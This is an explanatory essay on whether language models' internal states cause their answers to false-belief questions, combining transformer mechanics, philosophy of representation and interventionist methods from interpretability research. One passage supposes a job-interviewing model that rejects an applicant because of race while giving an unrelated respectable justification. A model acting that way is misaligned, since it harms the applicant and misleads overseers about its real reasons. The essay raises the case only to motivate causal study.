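# Do language models' internal states cause their answers about what others believe? The causal-role requirement and the evidence from interventions

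## False-belief questions and the inside of a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others, and to use these to predict what they will do. The term comes from a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Current models correctly answer many questions about what other people believe. Correct answers alone do not establish whether a model has internal states that represent those beliefs, or whether those states cause its answers. Researchers study this by changing a model's internal states and observing whether its answers change.

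### The false-belief task

Most of this work relies on one kind of test, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. In a recent version, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out again for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back and wants the wine, where will he look?

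David will look in the garage, because he was away when Marta moved the wine to the fridge. To say so, one has to set aside what one knows about the wine and answer from what David knows. If he had watched her move the bottles, "the fridge" would be both where he believes the wine is and where it actually is, so someone who ignored David could still pass. Experimenters often add a control question about where the object really is, as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes for the well-known version with two sisters, Sally and Anne. A wrong answer to the control question suggests trouble following the story, whatever the answer about the absent character.

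De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adopt two conditions for a valid test from earlier literature. The mental state being tested must differ from the test-taker's own, and no process simpler than attributing mental states should be enough to pass. The wine story meets the first condition by design. Ruling out simpler processes is much harder, especially for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

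A model that handles the story well has to keep track of both the wine and what David believes about it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use a shorter example in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is actually red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. The answer "red" comes from the model's own view of the facts, or what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the view of an omniscient reader. Other researchers look for that view, for instance by searching for a pattern in the network that distinguishes true statements from false ones. A belief-attributing state, by contrast, is an internal state that stands for what some other agent believes. The question here is whether the model has a state that stands for David's belief about the wine, and whether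 that state helps to produce the word "garage". Answering it doesn't require deciding whether the model itself believes anything about the wine.

### How a transformer turns a story into an answer

These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the design in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* by following one piece of text through the network. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. At this point the list for "bank" is the same in a story about rivers as in one about money, apart from some information about the word's position in the text.

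The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in, so that every word position has a running total. This running total is the residual stream, and the picture of the transformer built around it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The numbers at one position after one layer are an activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the exact update, which in words amounts to this:

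activation at position *i* after layer *l* = activation at *i* before layer *l* + what attention brings from positions 1 to *i* + what the feed-forward block computes at *i*

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each layer has several attention heads. A head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones, then computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the activations at those positions.

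After the last layer, the network multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix that yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The next token comes from that distribution.

Suppose the wine story ends with the unfinished sentence "David thinks the wine is in the". The model's answer depends on the activation at the final "the", a word that doesn't itself indicate where the wine is. If the model gives "garage" a high probability, attention must have carried information to that position from earlier in the text, perhaps in several stages. Attention reaches only backwards, so the activations over the words of the story are the same whatever question follows. The network must therefore compute anything about David's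 belief either over the story, before the question appears, or over the words of the question, and experimenters can look in both places.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is what they represent. *What the hell is a representation anyway* applies this distinction to neural networks, where the vehicles are aspects of the network. In the wine story, the vehicle might be a pattern in the activation at the final "the", and its content might be that David thinks the wine is in the garage.

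Content has truth conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* notes. A state with the content "David thinks the wine is in the garage" is accurate as long as David thinks so, wherever the wine is, but a state with the content "the wine is in the garage" became inaccurate when Marta moved the wine to the fridge. Either state could raise the probability of the word "garage", so the output alone does not show which one a model has.

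The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content* (2013), describes the vehicle of a representation as a physical state that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. On this view, a pattern that accompanies right answers without contributing to them is not a representation. The causal-role requirement is the demand that an internal state that attributes beliefs to others help to produce the model's answers. Philosophers have their own arguments for this requirement.

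### How well models do

Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the forty tasks by hand so that the model could not have memorised them. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 nonetheless gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag held chocolate.

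*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement, covering 41 models whose weights anyone can download. It reuses 192 passages from a 2023 study by Trott and other co-authors, which wrote twelve scenarios, including the wine story, in sixteen versions each. In half of the versions, the first character sees the object being moved. In the final sentence, the character either "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it. The order in which the two places appear also varies, but each place is always named exactly twice. For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the original place and the new one.

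In 14 of the 41 models, whether the character had seen the move made a statistically reliable difference to these probabilities, always in the right direction. The average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The best models, from the OLMo 2 family at 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who had each read one passage scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 percentage points more accuracy. Phrasing the passage as a question changed little for models trained to follow instructions. Seven further models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4%.

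Trott and colleagues left out the leading companies' closed models, which do far better on the standard stories. De Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 scored perfectly on the Sally-Anne test, including a harder form about what one character thinks another believes. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with a game instead of stories, a form of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to theirs and outperformed the human players.

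Even so, de Haan and colleagues found some altered stories that every model they tried got wrong. In one, somebody moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while its owner is at school. The story changes the usual set-up in a way that the researchers consider trivial only for someone who pictures the scene. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the usual version.

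### One right answer, several ways to reach it

Claude's mistake suggests that a model can recognise the type of story and give the answer that usually goes with it. On an unaltered story, this shortcut would have produced the correct answer and gone unnoticed. Other shortcuts are possible too, and the table shows the answers that five rules would produce for four versions of the wine story.

| Rule | David away, garage named last | David away, fridge named last | David watching, garage named last | David watching, fridge named last |
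|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where David believes the wine is | garage | garage | fridge | fridge |
| Say where the wine is | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Repeat the last place named | garage | fridge | garage | fridge |
| Give the usual answer to this type of story | garage | garage | garage | garage |
| Name the first place if the text contains "while David is gone", otherwise the new place | garage | garage | fridge | fridge |

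On the first version alone, four of the five rules give the right answer. A balanced set of stories, like the one Trott and colleagues used, lowers the accuracy of three of the shortcuts to 50%. Such controls can also lower a model's score sharply. Steele and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on questions about what one character thinks another believes when the text named only one colour, so that copying the colour was enough. It scored 28% when the text named two colours.

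Balancing the stories does not rule out the last rule in the table, because its answers match those of belief tracking in all four columns. Telling the two apart takes a different question, such as where Marta will look. Marta moved the wine and always knows where it is. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, put this question to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one of the best performers among the 41 models. The model leaned towards the original place when the sentence read "Marta thinks", and also when David had the false belief, even though the question was not about him. It could report where the object started and ended up and who had moved it, but not who had first put it down. Rules keyed to the wording would produce roughly these errors, but interference between two characters whom the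 model does track would produce similar ones. The errors come from one mid-sized model, and larger ones may well be more coherent. Still, a model can evidently score among the best open models without consistently tracking who knows what.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models to two different standards. Some researchers want a model to give the answers people give, while others want it to reach them by the computation people use. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. The causal-role requirement is weaker than a demand for human computation, since a model could meet it while tracking David's belief in a way people don't. The robot still fails this weaker requirement, but its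 behaviour in front of the mirror wouldn't show that.

More behavioural tests help because each well-designed one rules out some shortcuts, but they cannot rule out all of them, and later models may have trained on a test once it is public. Researchers also cannot safely rely on the reasoning that many models now write out before answering because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, it does not always include the considerations that produced the answer.

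Anyone who has a neural network's weights can also look for evidence inside it, by recording every activation and overwriting any of them in the middle of a run. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to find out whether models had learned a systematic solution or relied on superficial statistical association. Researchers can train a small classifier to read David's belief off the activations, or insert activations from a run on another story and see whether the answer changes to match. Both methods need access to the weights, so the evidence comes from open models such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo. Extending it to the closed models with perfect scores is an inference.

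## Why a belief state is expected to cause the answer

The causal-role requirement grew out of arguments about people's own beliefs. For example, David's belief that the wine is in the garage explains why he walks there. The corresponding state in a language model would be about David's belief and would explain the model's answer. Applying the arguments to models therefore takes an extra step, and not all of their premises hold for models. Some of the arguments support only the claim that beliefs are causes, while others support the stronger claim that each belief is a separate state that can act on its own.

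### Having a reason and acting on it

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, with a 1963 essay he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude toward some kind of action with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on.

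His argument has three steps:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.
2. The reason is present and makes sense of the action whether or not the person acts for it, so neither fact explains the difference.
3. The best available explanation is that the reason someone acts for is the one that causes the action.

Davidson gives the example of a man who poisons Charles. The man wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which wish made him do it. He can be mistaken only if one wish contributed to the act in a way the other did not. The third step is open to challenge, since someone might find a better account of the word "because", though Davidson held that nobody had.

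One objection was that causes fall under laws, and nobody knows any strict laws connecting reasons with actions. Davidson replied that people can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in neurological or physical terms rather than in terms of reasons. By the same reasoning, a belief could be a cause in a neural network even if the only exact regularities there concern numbers. But the argument doesn't imply that each belief has a separate place in the brain or the network.

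### Thinking as a causal sequence

Jerry Fodor gave a more definite account of the inner states in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later books, where he argued that thinking is a causal sequence of states with content. Suppose someone knows that David left before the wine was moved out of the garage and that nobody has told him about the move. She concludes that he still thinks the wine is in the garage. Her conclusion is reasonable because of what her premises are about, but a brain can respond only to the physical properties of its states. Fodor proposed that each state has a physical form as well as a content, and that the forms cause one another in a way that matches the relations between the contents, much as in a computer. Views of this kind are called representationalist.

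*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes two conditions from Fodor, that a representation must have causal powers and that its effects must resemble ordinary reasoning. It explains the need for causal powers with Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello and that learned to continue games with legal moves. A probe, a small separate classifier, could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from those moves, in which case the model would never have used a board. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

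Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy Fodor's conditions and those of three other traditions, which respectively require representations to carry information about the world, mirror its structure, or result from a selection process like evolution. They make a good case that models represent something. But their evidence of causal powers comes from board games, grammar and stored facts, and none of it concerns what a character in a story believes.

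### Separate beliefs and distributed networks

According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, common-sense psychology expects beliefs to be functionally discrete and to have content, as well as to help cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity. If beliefs are discrete, a person can lose one and keep the rest. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

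A person can also hold a belief that supports a conclusion but reach that conclusion from a different belief. In one of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, from his belief about the train, or from both. On the common-sense view, there is usually a fact about which of these happened.

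Ramsey and his co-authors then described a neural network for which there seemed to be no such fact. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to judge sixteen sentences, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). They trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' connection strengths differed in many places, but no identifiable part of the new network stood for the added sentence. Each connection helped store many sentences, and many connections contributed to every answer. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask whether the stored information about one sentence had caused a given answer.

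From this they concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in the head matches the common-sense idea of a belief, and beliefs, like phlogiston (the substance once thought to escape from burning things), don't exist. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument from such networks to the elimination of beliefs, and points out that such arguments presuppose that common-sense psychology is a theory. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of that theory and still apply the word "belief" to whatever information-bearing inner state psychology eventually finds. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard phlogiston would exist too, because it would really be oxygen.

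A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the right addresses could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain a similar hidden encoding and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that one was likely. In a language model, the matching discovery would be a state that researchers can change so that the answer about David changes but the answers about Marta and about the wine itself stay the same. The state should also be able to remain present in the network without affecting the answer when the question is about something else. Experiments that swap activations between runs can look for both properties.

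Some critics had already suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation. Ramsey and colleagues rejected this because people hold beliefs for years without using them, whereas an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input. They also objected that a network has at most one pattern at a time. These objections are much weaker against a belief-attributing state in a transformer. The model needs to track David's belief only during the story and the questions about it. It also has many activations, each made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves room for states about David, Marta and the wine at the same time.

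### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

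Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, answering well is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its answers matters too. But Block allowed that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing answers and leaves open which others would count as intelligent, so it does not establish that a system must have a separate state for every belief.

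Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block's strongest example against this view is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and appears to be a genius, but is only passing each grandmaster's moves on to the other. People stop admiring Jones when they learn where his moves came from, even though the moves are as good as before.

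A look-up table for the wine story would list each version of the text with the right answer beside it. It could score perfectly without any state that represented David's belief. There is good evidence that language models do more than look up answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites a version of Othello-GPT whose training data lacked a quarter of the possible games. When tested on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the best model with ordinary training. Yetman accepts that success on unfamiliar inputs does not by itself prove that a model uses representations. Success on unfamiliar false-belief stories would also not prove that a model represents beliefs, because a rule keyed to the wording would work on those stories too.

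### Why causing the answer is not enough

In a look-up table, the entry for a story causes the answer, so the table would meet a requirement of causation alone. William Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, made a related complaint in 2017, which Yetman quotes. Ramsey objected that work on neural networks treats almost any causal intermediary between input and output as a representation. He thought this was turning the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", an outlook he considered empty. By that standard, an activation that registers a comma is a representation if it affects the next word, and finding that a model has representations is uninformative.

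Yetman responds that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman takes no position on whether each condition is necessary.

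Information here means mutual information, which has an exact definition. If *Z* is the place where David thinks the wine is and *R* is the internal state, then

*I*(*Z*, *R*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before one looks at the state *R*, and *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains after. If David believes in the garage in half of the stories and in the fridge in the other half, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A state that always differs between the two kinds of story removes all the uncertainty, so it carries one bit. But if the phrase "while David is gone" appears in exactly the stories where he has the false belief, a state that registers only the phrase also carries one bit. The amount of information therefore doesn't distinguish this state from one that represents David's belief. A causal role doesn't necessarily distinguish them either, since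 both could produce the word "garage".

Yetman's conditions about use restrict which causes count. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Its owner can navigate with it or soak up spilled milk with it. The map helps cause the result in both cases, but its information about the streets makes a difference only when the owner navigates, and its information about the ink makes no difference in either case. Likewise, a belief-attributing state would have to affect the answer in a way that suits a state about David's belief, and finding out whether it does requires interventions. Philosophers also dispute whether a state's content can cause anything, or whether only the vehicle that carries the content can. As most researchers apply the causal-role requirement, a state meets it if the vehicle is a cause and its effects fit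 the content.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a separate inner state behind each belief. One such view is interpretationism, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is sufficiently complex and best explained by them, and its internal states are not directly relevant. Dispositionalists hold the closely related view that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to feel and reason in certain ways, and it allows for in-between cases in which someone has only some of the dispositions typical of a belief. A model that answers well about David but badly about Marta might be such a case, and there would then be no hidden fact about whether it "really" keeps track of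 beliefs.

In Dennett's best-known example against Fodor, someone who has watched a chess program play remarks that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and useful for predicting the program's moves, but no part of the program represents this policy. The policy results from many other things that the program does represent. If that counts as a belief, a belief does not need its own internal state.

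Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules by which a system thinks from the particular thoughts it has. The rules can be implicit in how the system works, but the thoughts must be explicit states if they are to cause anything. This seems right for the wine story. A general policy of assuming that people believe what they last saw could be spread across a network's weights, without a separate state of its own. But David's belief changes from one story to the next while the weights stay fixed, so something in the activations has to change with it. Experiments have to determine whether that is a single state about David or a set of scattered cues.

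Interpretationists can also reply to Block that nobody could build his machine. Suppose that at every point in a conversation only ten words would be sensible. A conversation of 1,000 words could then go in 10<sup>1000</sup> ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real system that copes with open-ended conversation must therefore have a better method than looking up the answers, so its behaviour is evidence about how it works inside. This argument is persuasive for conversation in general, but much less so for false-belief stories, where a few shortcuts can be enough to answer many questions correctly.

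Not all philosophers who look for beliefs inside language models regard inner states as essential to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concede that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation of truth. Decision theorists, for example, infer people's beliefs from their choices. If someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method is hard to apply to language models, which have no obvious use for money, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside them, since researchers can examine a model's internals far more easily than a person's brain. Their remarks that models do very little apply less well to current models, which carry out long tasks on their own, but researchers still have better access to models' internals than to people's brains.

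They also give a practical reason to care about causes. A model that interviews job applicants might reject someone because of race and give a respectable justification that had nothing to do with the decision. This is Davidson's distinction again, and it matters on any view of what a belief is. An interpretationist could try to draw it from behaviour alone by asking what the system would have done without one of its reasons, but Ramsey and colleagues describe a case where that fails. Alice goes to her office to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, but that isn't why she goes. She might have gone to send it even if she hadn't wanted to see the assistant, so asking what she would have done without one of these reasons doesn't show which one caused her to go.

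The disagreement is less clear-cut than the labels suggest. Goldstein and Levinstein list Davidson himself among the prominent interpretationists. A philosopher can hold both that a person's overall behaviour settles what she believes and that her beliefs cause what she does, as long as the philosopher does not require a separate part of the brain for each belief.

### From having beliefs to attributing them

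Davidson's first premise applies to attribution almost unchanged. A model could have a state that stands for David's belief and still say "garage" only because the story named the garage last. The state's content would fit the answer, but the state would not have contributed to it. Davidson was writing about intentional actions, and it is debatable whether producing a word is one. Even if it isn't, saying "garage" because of the state still differs from saying it because the story named the garage last.

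Fodor's condition about reasoning becomes more demanding for a state about David's belief. The state should combine with other information to yield further conclusions, for example that David will be surprised to find no wine in the garage, or that Marta could save him a trip by speaking up. A state that yields only the word "garage" in one kind of sentence would be a poor candidate for a state about his belief. Discreteness also matters more here. A person's own beliefs about the wine can form one consistent picture, but someone following the story has to keep David's view separate from Marta's and from the facts, even though all three are about the same bottles. The premise that beliefs last for years does not carry over, because a reader may stop thinking about David when the story ends.

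Asking whether a model represents what others believe also avoids much of the difficulty of deciding whether it has beliefs of its own. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to attributing either to models, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, or that a stable aim such as pleasing the user might explain the varying outputs, but they don't settle the matter. A model could have a belief-attributing state without wanting anything, though instability would still count against crediting it with one if the state guided the answer under one phrasing of the question and not under another.

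Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, but even that tag would not be a belief-attributing state. In the wine story, it should mark "the wine is in the garage" as false and "David thinks the wine is in the garage" as true. Finding the tag would show what the model treats as true in the story, but not how the model worked out what David thinks or whether it uses that result when someone asks where he will look.

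## What counts as causing: interventions and counterfactual dependence

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that always matches David's belief about the wine. They still have to show that it helps produce the model's answer, which requires a definition of causing that an experiment can test. Most rely on interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward worked out a detailed version in 2003, and the hard part was defining "the right way".

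### Observing a state and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the problem with a barometer. A change in air pressure moves the needle and also brings on a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. If *X* is the reading and *Y* is the storm, then

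*P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) ≠ *P*(*Y*), but *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = *P*(*Y*)

The same thing can happen inside a language model. Imagine a set of wine stories, with David away in half of them, and a model that answers correctly every time. Some pattern in its activations appears whenever a story contains the phrase "while David is gone". The phrase also causes the model to answer "garage", but the pattern plays no part in this. The model answers "garage" in half of the stories overall, and in all of those where the pattern is present. Yet if researchers switched the pattern on in every story, the model would still answer "garage" in only half of them.

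A probe could read this idle pattern perfectly. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare such a finding to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do it, but the pond does not represent the word.

Woodward defines an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* by four rules:

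1. The intervention alone fixes the value of *X*, overriding its usual causes.
2. It does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
4. It leaves all other causes of *Y* unchanged, except those on the path from *X* to *Y*.

The second rule excludes placebo effects, in which patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of the drug in it. *X* is then a cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. For a state *R* that can take the values *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the size of the effect on David's answer is

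*P*("garage" | do(*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub>), story) − *P*("garage" | do(*R* = *r*<sub>2</sub>), story)

The story appears in the formula because the same change can matter a great deal in one text and not at all in another.

Researchers who overwrite an activation easily satisfy the first rule, since their numbers replace the ones the network computed. They can also repeat a run exactly with a single change, which no doctor can do with a patient. Whether they satisfy the second rule depends on what they take *X* to be. If *X* is just the list of numbers, they do, because the overwrite affects the answer only through those numbers. But if *X* is what the numbers encode about David's belief, overwriting them may also change other things they encode, such as which place the story named last. That could change the answer by itself, as a placebo does. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these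 experiments arises because researchers can set the numbers exactly but can't control everything the numbers encode.

Interventions also give a definite meaning to counterfactual dependence, the claim that the answer would have been different had the state been different. An intervention changes only the model's state about David and the effects of that state, while the story stays the same. In everyday reasoning, one might instead suppose that a different state would have required a different story. If the answer changes under the intervention, that is good evidence that the state causes the answer. If the answer stays the same, that is weaker evidence against causation, because a backup process might have produced the same answer.

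Interventionism does not require causes to be inner states. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* uses it to defend Dennett's view of belief, arguing that beliefs can influence behaviour even if they are not brain states. On such a view, an experimenter could intervene on a person's belief by telling that person something. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to edit the story, but an edit changes every activation that depends on the edited words, so it cannot show which activations affected the answer. Researchers have to intervene on the activations directly to test the causal-role requirement.

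### Three proposals for language models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property of the text if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property (information), the model uses that information to perform its task (use), and the activations could in principle be wrong about the property (misrepresentation).

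A probe that works on texts outside its training set is enough to establish information. Ordinary probing goes no further than this, as Millière and Buckner point out. Testing for use takes an intervention that makes the activations less informative about the property and otherwise leaves them alone. Since nobody knows exactly how the downstream part reads the activations, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. If *g* is a probe for David's belief, *h* is the original activation and *a*(*h*) is the altered one, the intervention has to make the probe less certain:

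*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

Here *H* is the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. The inequality should hold for every accurate probe that might plausibly read the state the way the model does, because the model could be using information that one probe misses.

Harding adds a control condition. For any other property, with its own probe *g*<sub>*Y*</sub>, the prediction should hardly change:

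*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*g*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*h*) ‖ *g*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. If the intervention passes both tests, the model's output should get worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding takes from an anonymous referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural leaves them at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has disturbed something else. Likewise, removing the information about David's belief should leave a model giving the garage and the fridge similar probabilities, rather than answering "cellar".

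Researchers cannot check every other property, so Harding recommends checking those that appear in rival explanations, comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size, and using texts that separate correlated properties. For example, the activations might represent where the wine was when David left rather than where he believes it is. The two locations are always the same in the standard story, but they differ if Marta phones him to say that she has moved the bottles. When researchers cannot change one property without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

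The test for misrepresentation reverses the procedure. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers move the activation towards "noun". If the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence, misrepresentation explains the error. Researchers could try this on the story about Sam and the transparent bag by moving a state that stands for her belief from "chocolate" to "popcorn" and checking whether the answer changes. A model misrepresents a character's belief when its state gets that belief wrong, whether or not the belief is true. For example, it would misrepresent David's belief if its state still had him believing the bottles were in the garage after he had seen Marta move them.

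Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a model's own beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on topics the model can be expected to know. They should be logically consistent and stay the same when statements are reworded, and the same decoding method should work across subjects. The model should also tend to use the decoded state "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. In their example, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, this is evidence that it uses that state to choose its answer.

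Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments show why accuracy is not enough. Probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth. Similarly, a probe for a model's internal states about another person's belief is accurate if its output matches what that person believes, but it could be detecting something that only correlates with the belief.

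Yetman's four conditions (information, exploitability, behaviour and role) apply to any representation, whether or not it concerns belief. Researchers test for exploitability by intervening on an internal state and checking whether the system's behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content.

### Where the proposals disagree

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a model might represent David's belief for the task of completing "David thinks the wine is in the" but not for any other task. Yetman objects that this gives up much of what makes representations useful in explanations. A person's map of Toronto explains how she gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets between any other two points in the city. Yetman has the stronger case for belief, since people attribute a belief to David to predict many things about him. Still, every experiment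 uses a particular task, so researchers can support a general claim only by accumulating results of the kind Harding describes.

The three proposals also differ over misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, since a model that can mark claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman leaves it out. He concludes that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains success or failure by itself, since the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. For example, a map that is accurate only about highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while a driver with a perfect map can still get lost by holding it upside down.

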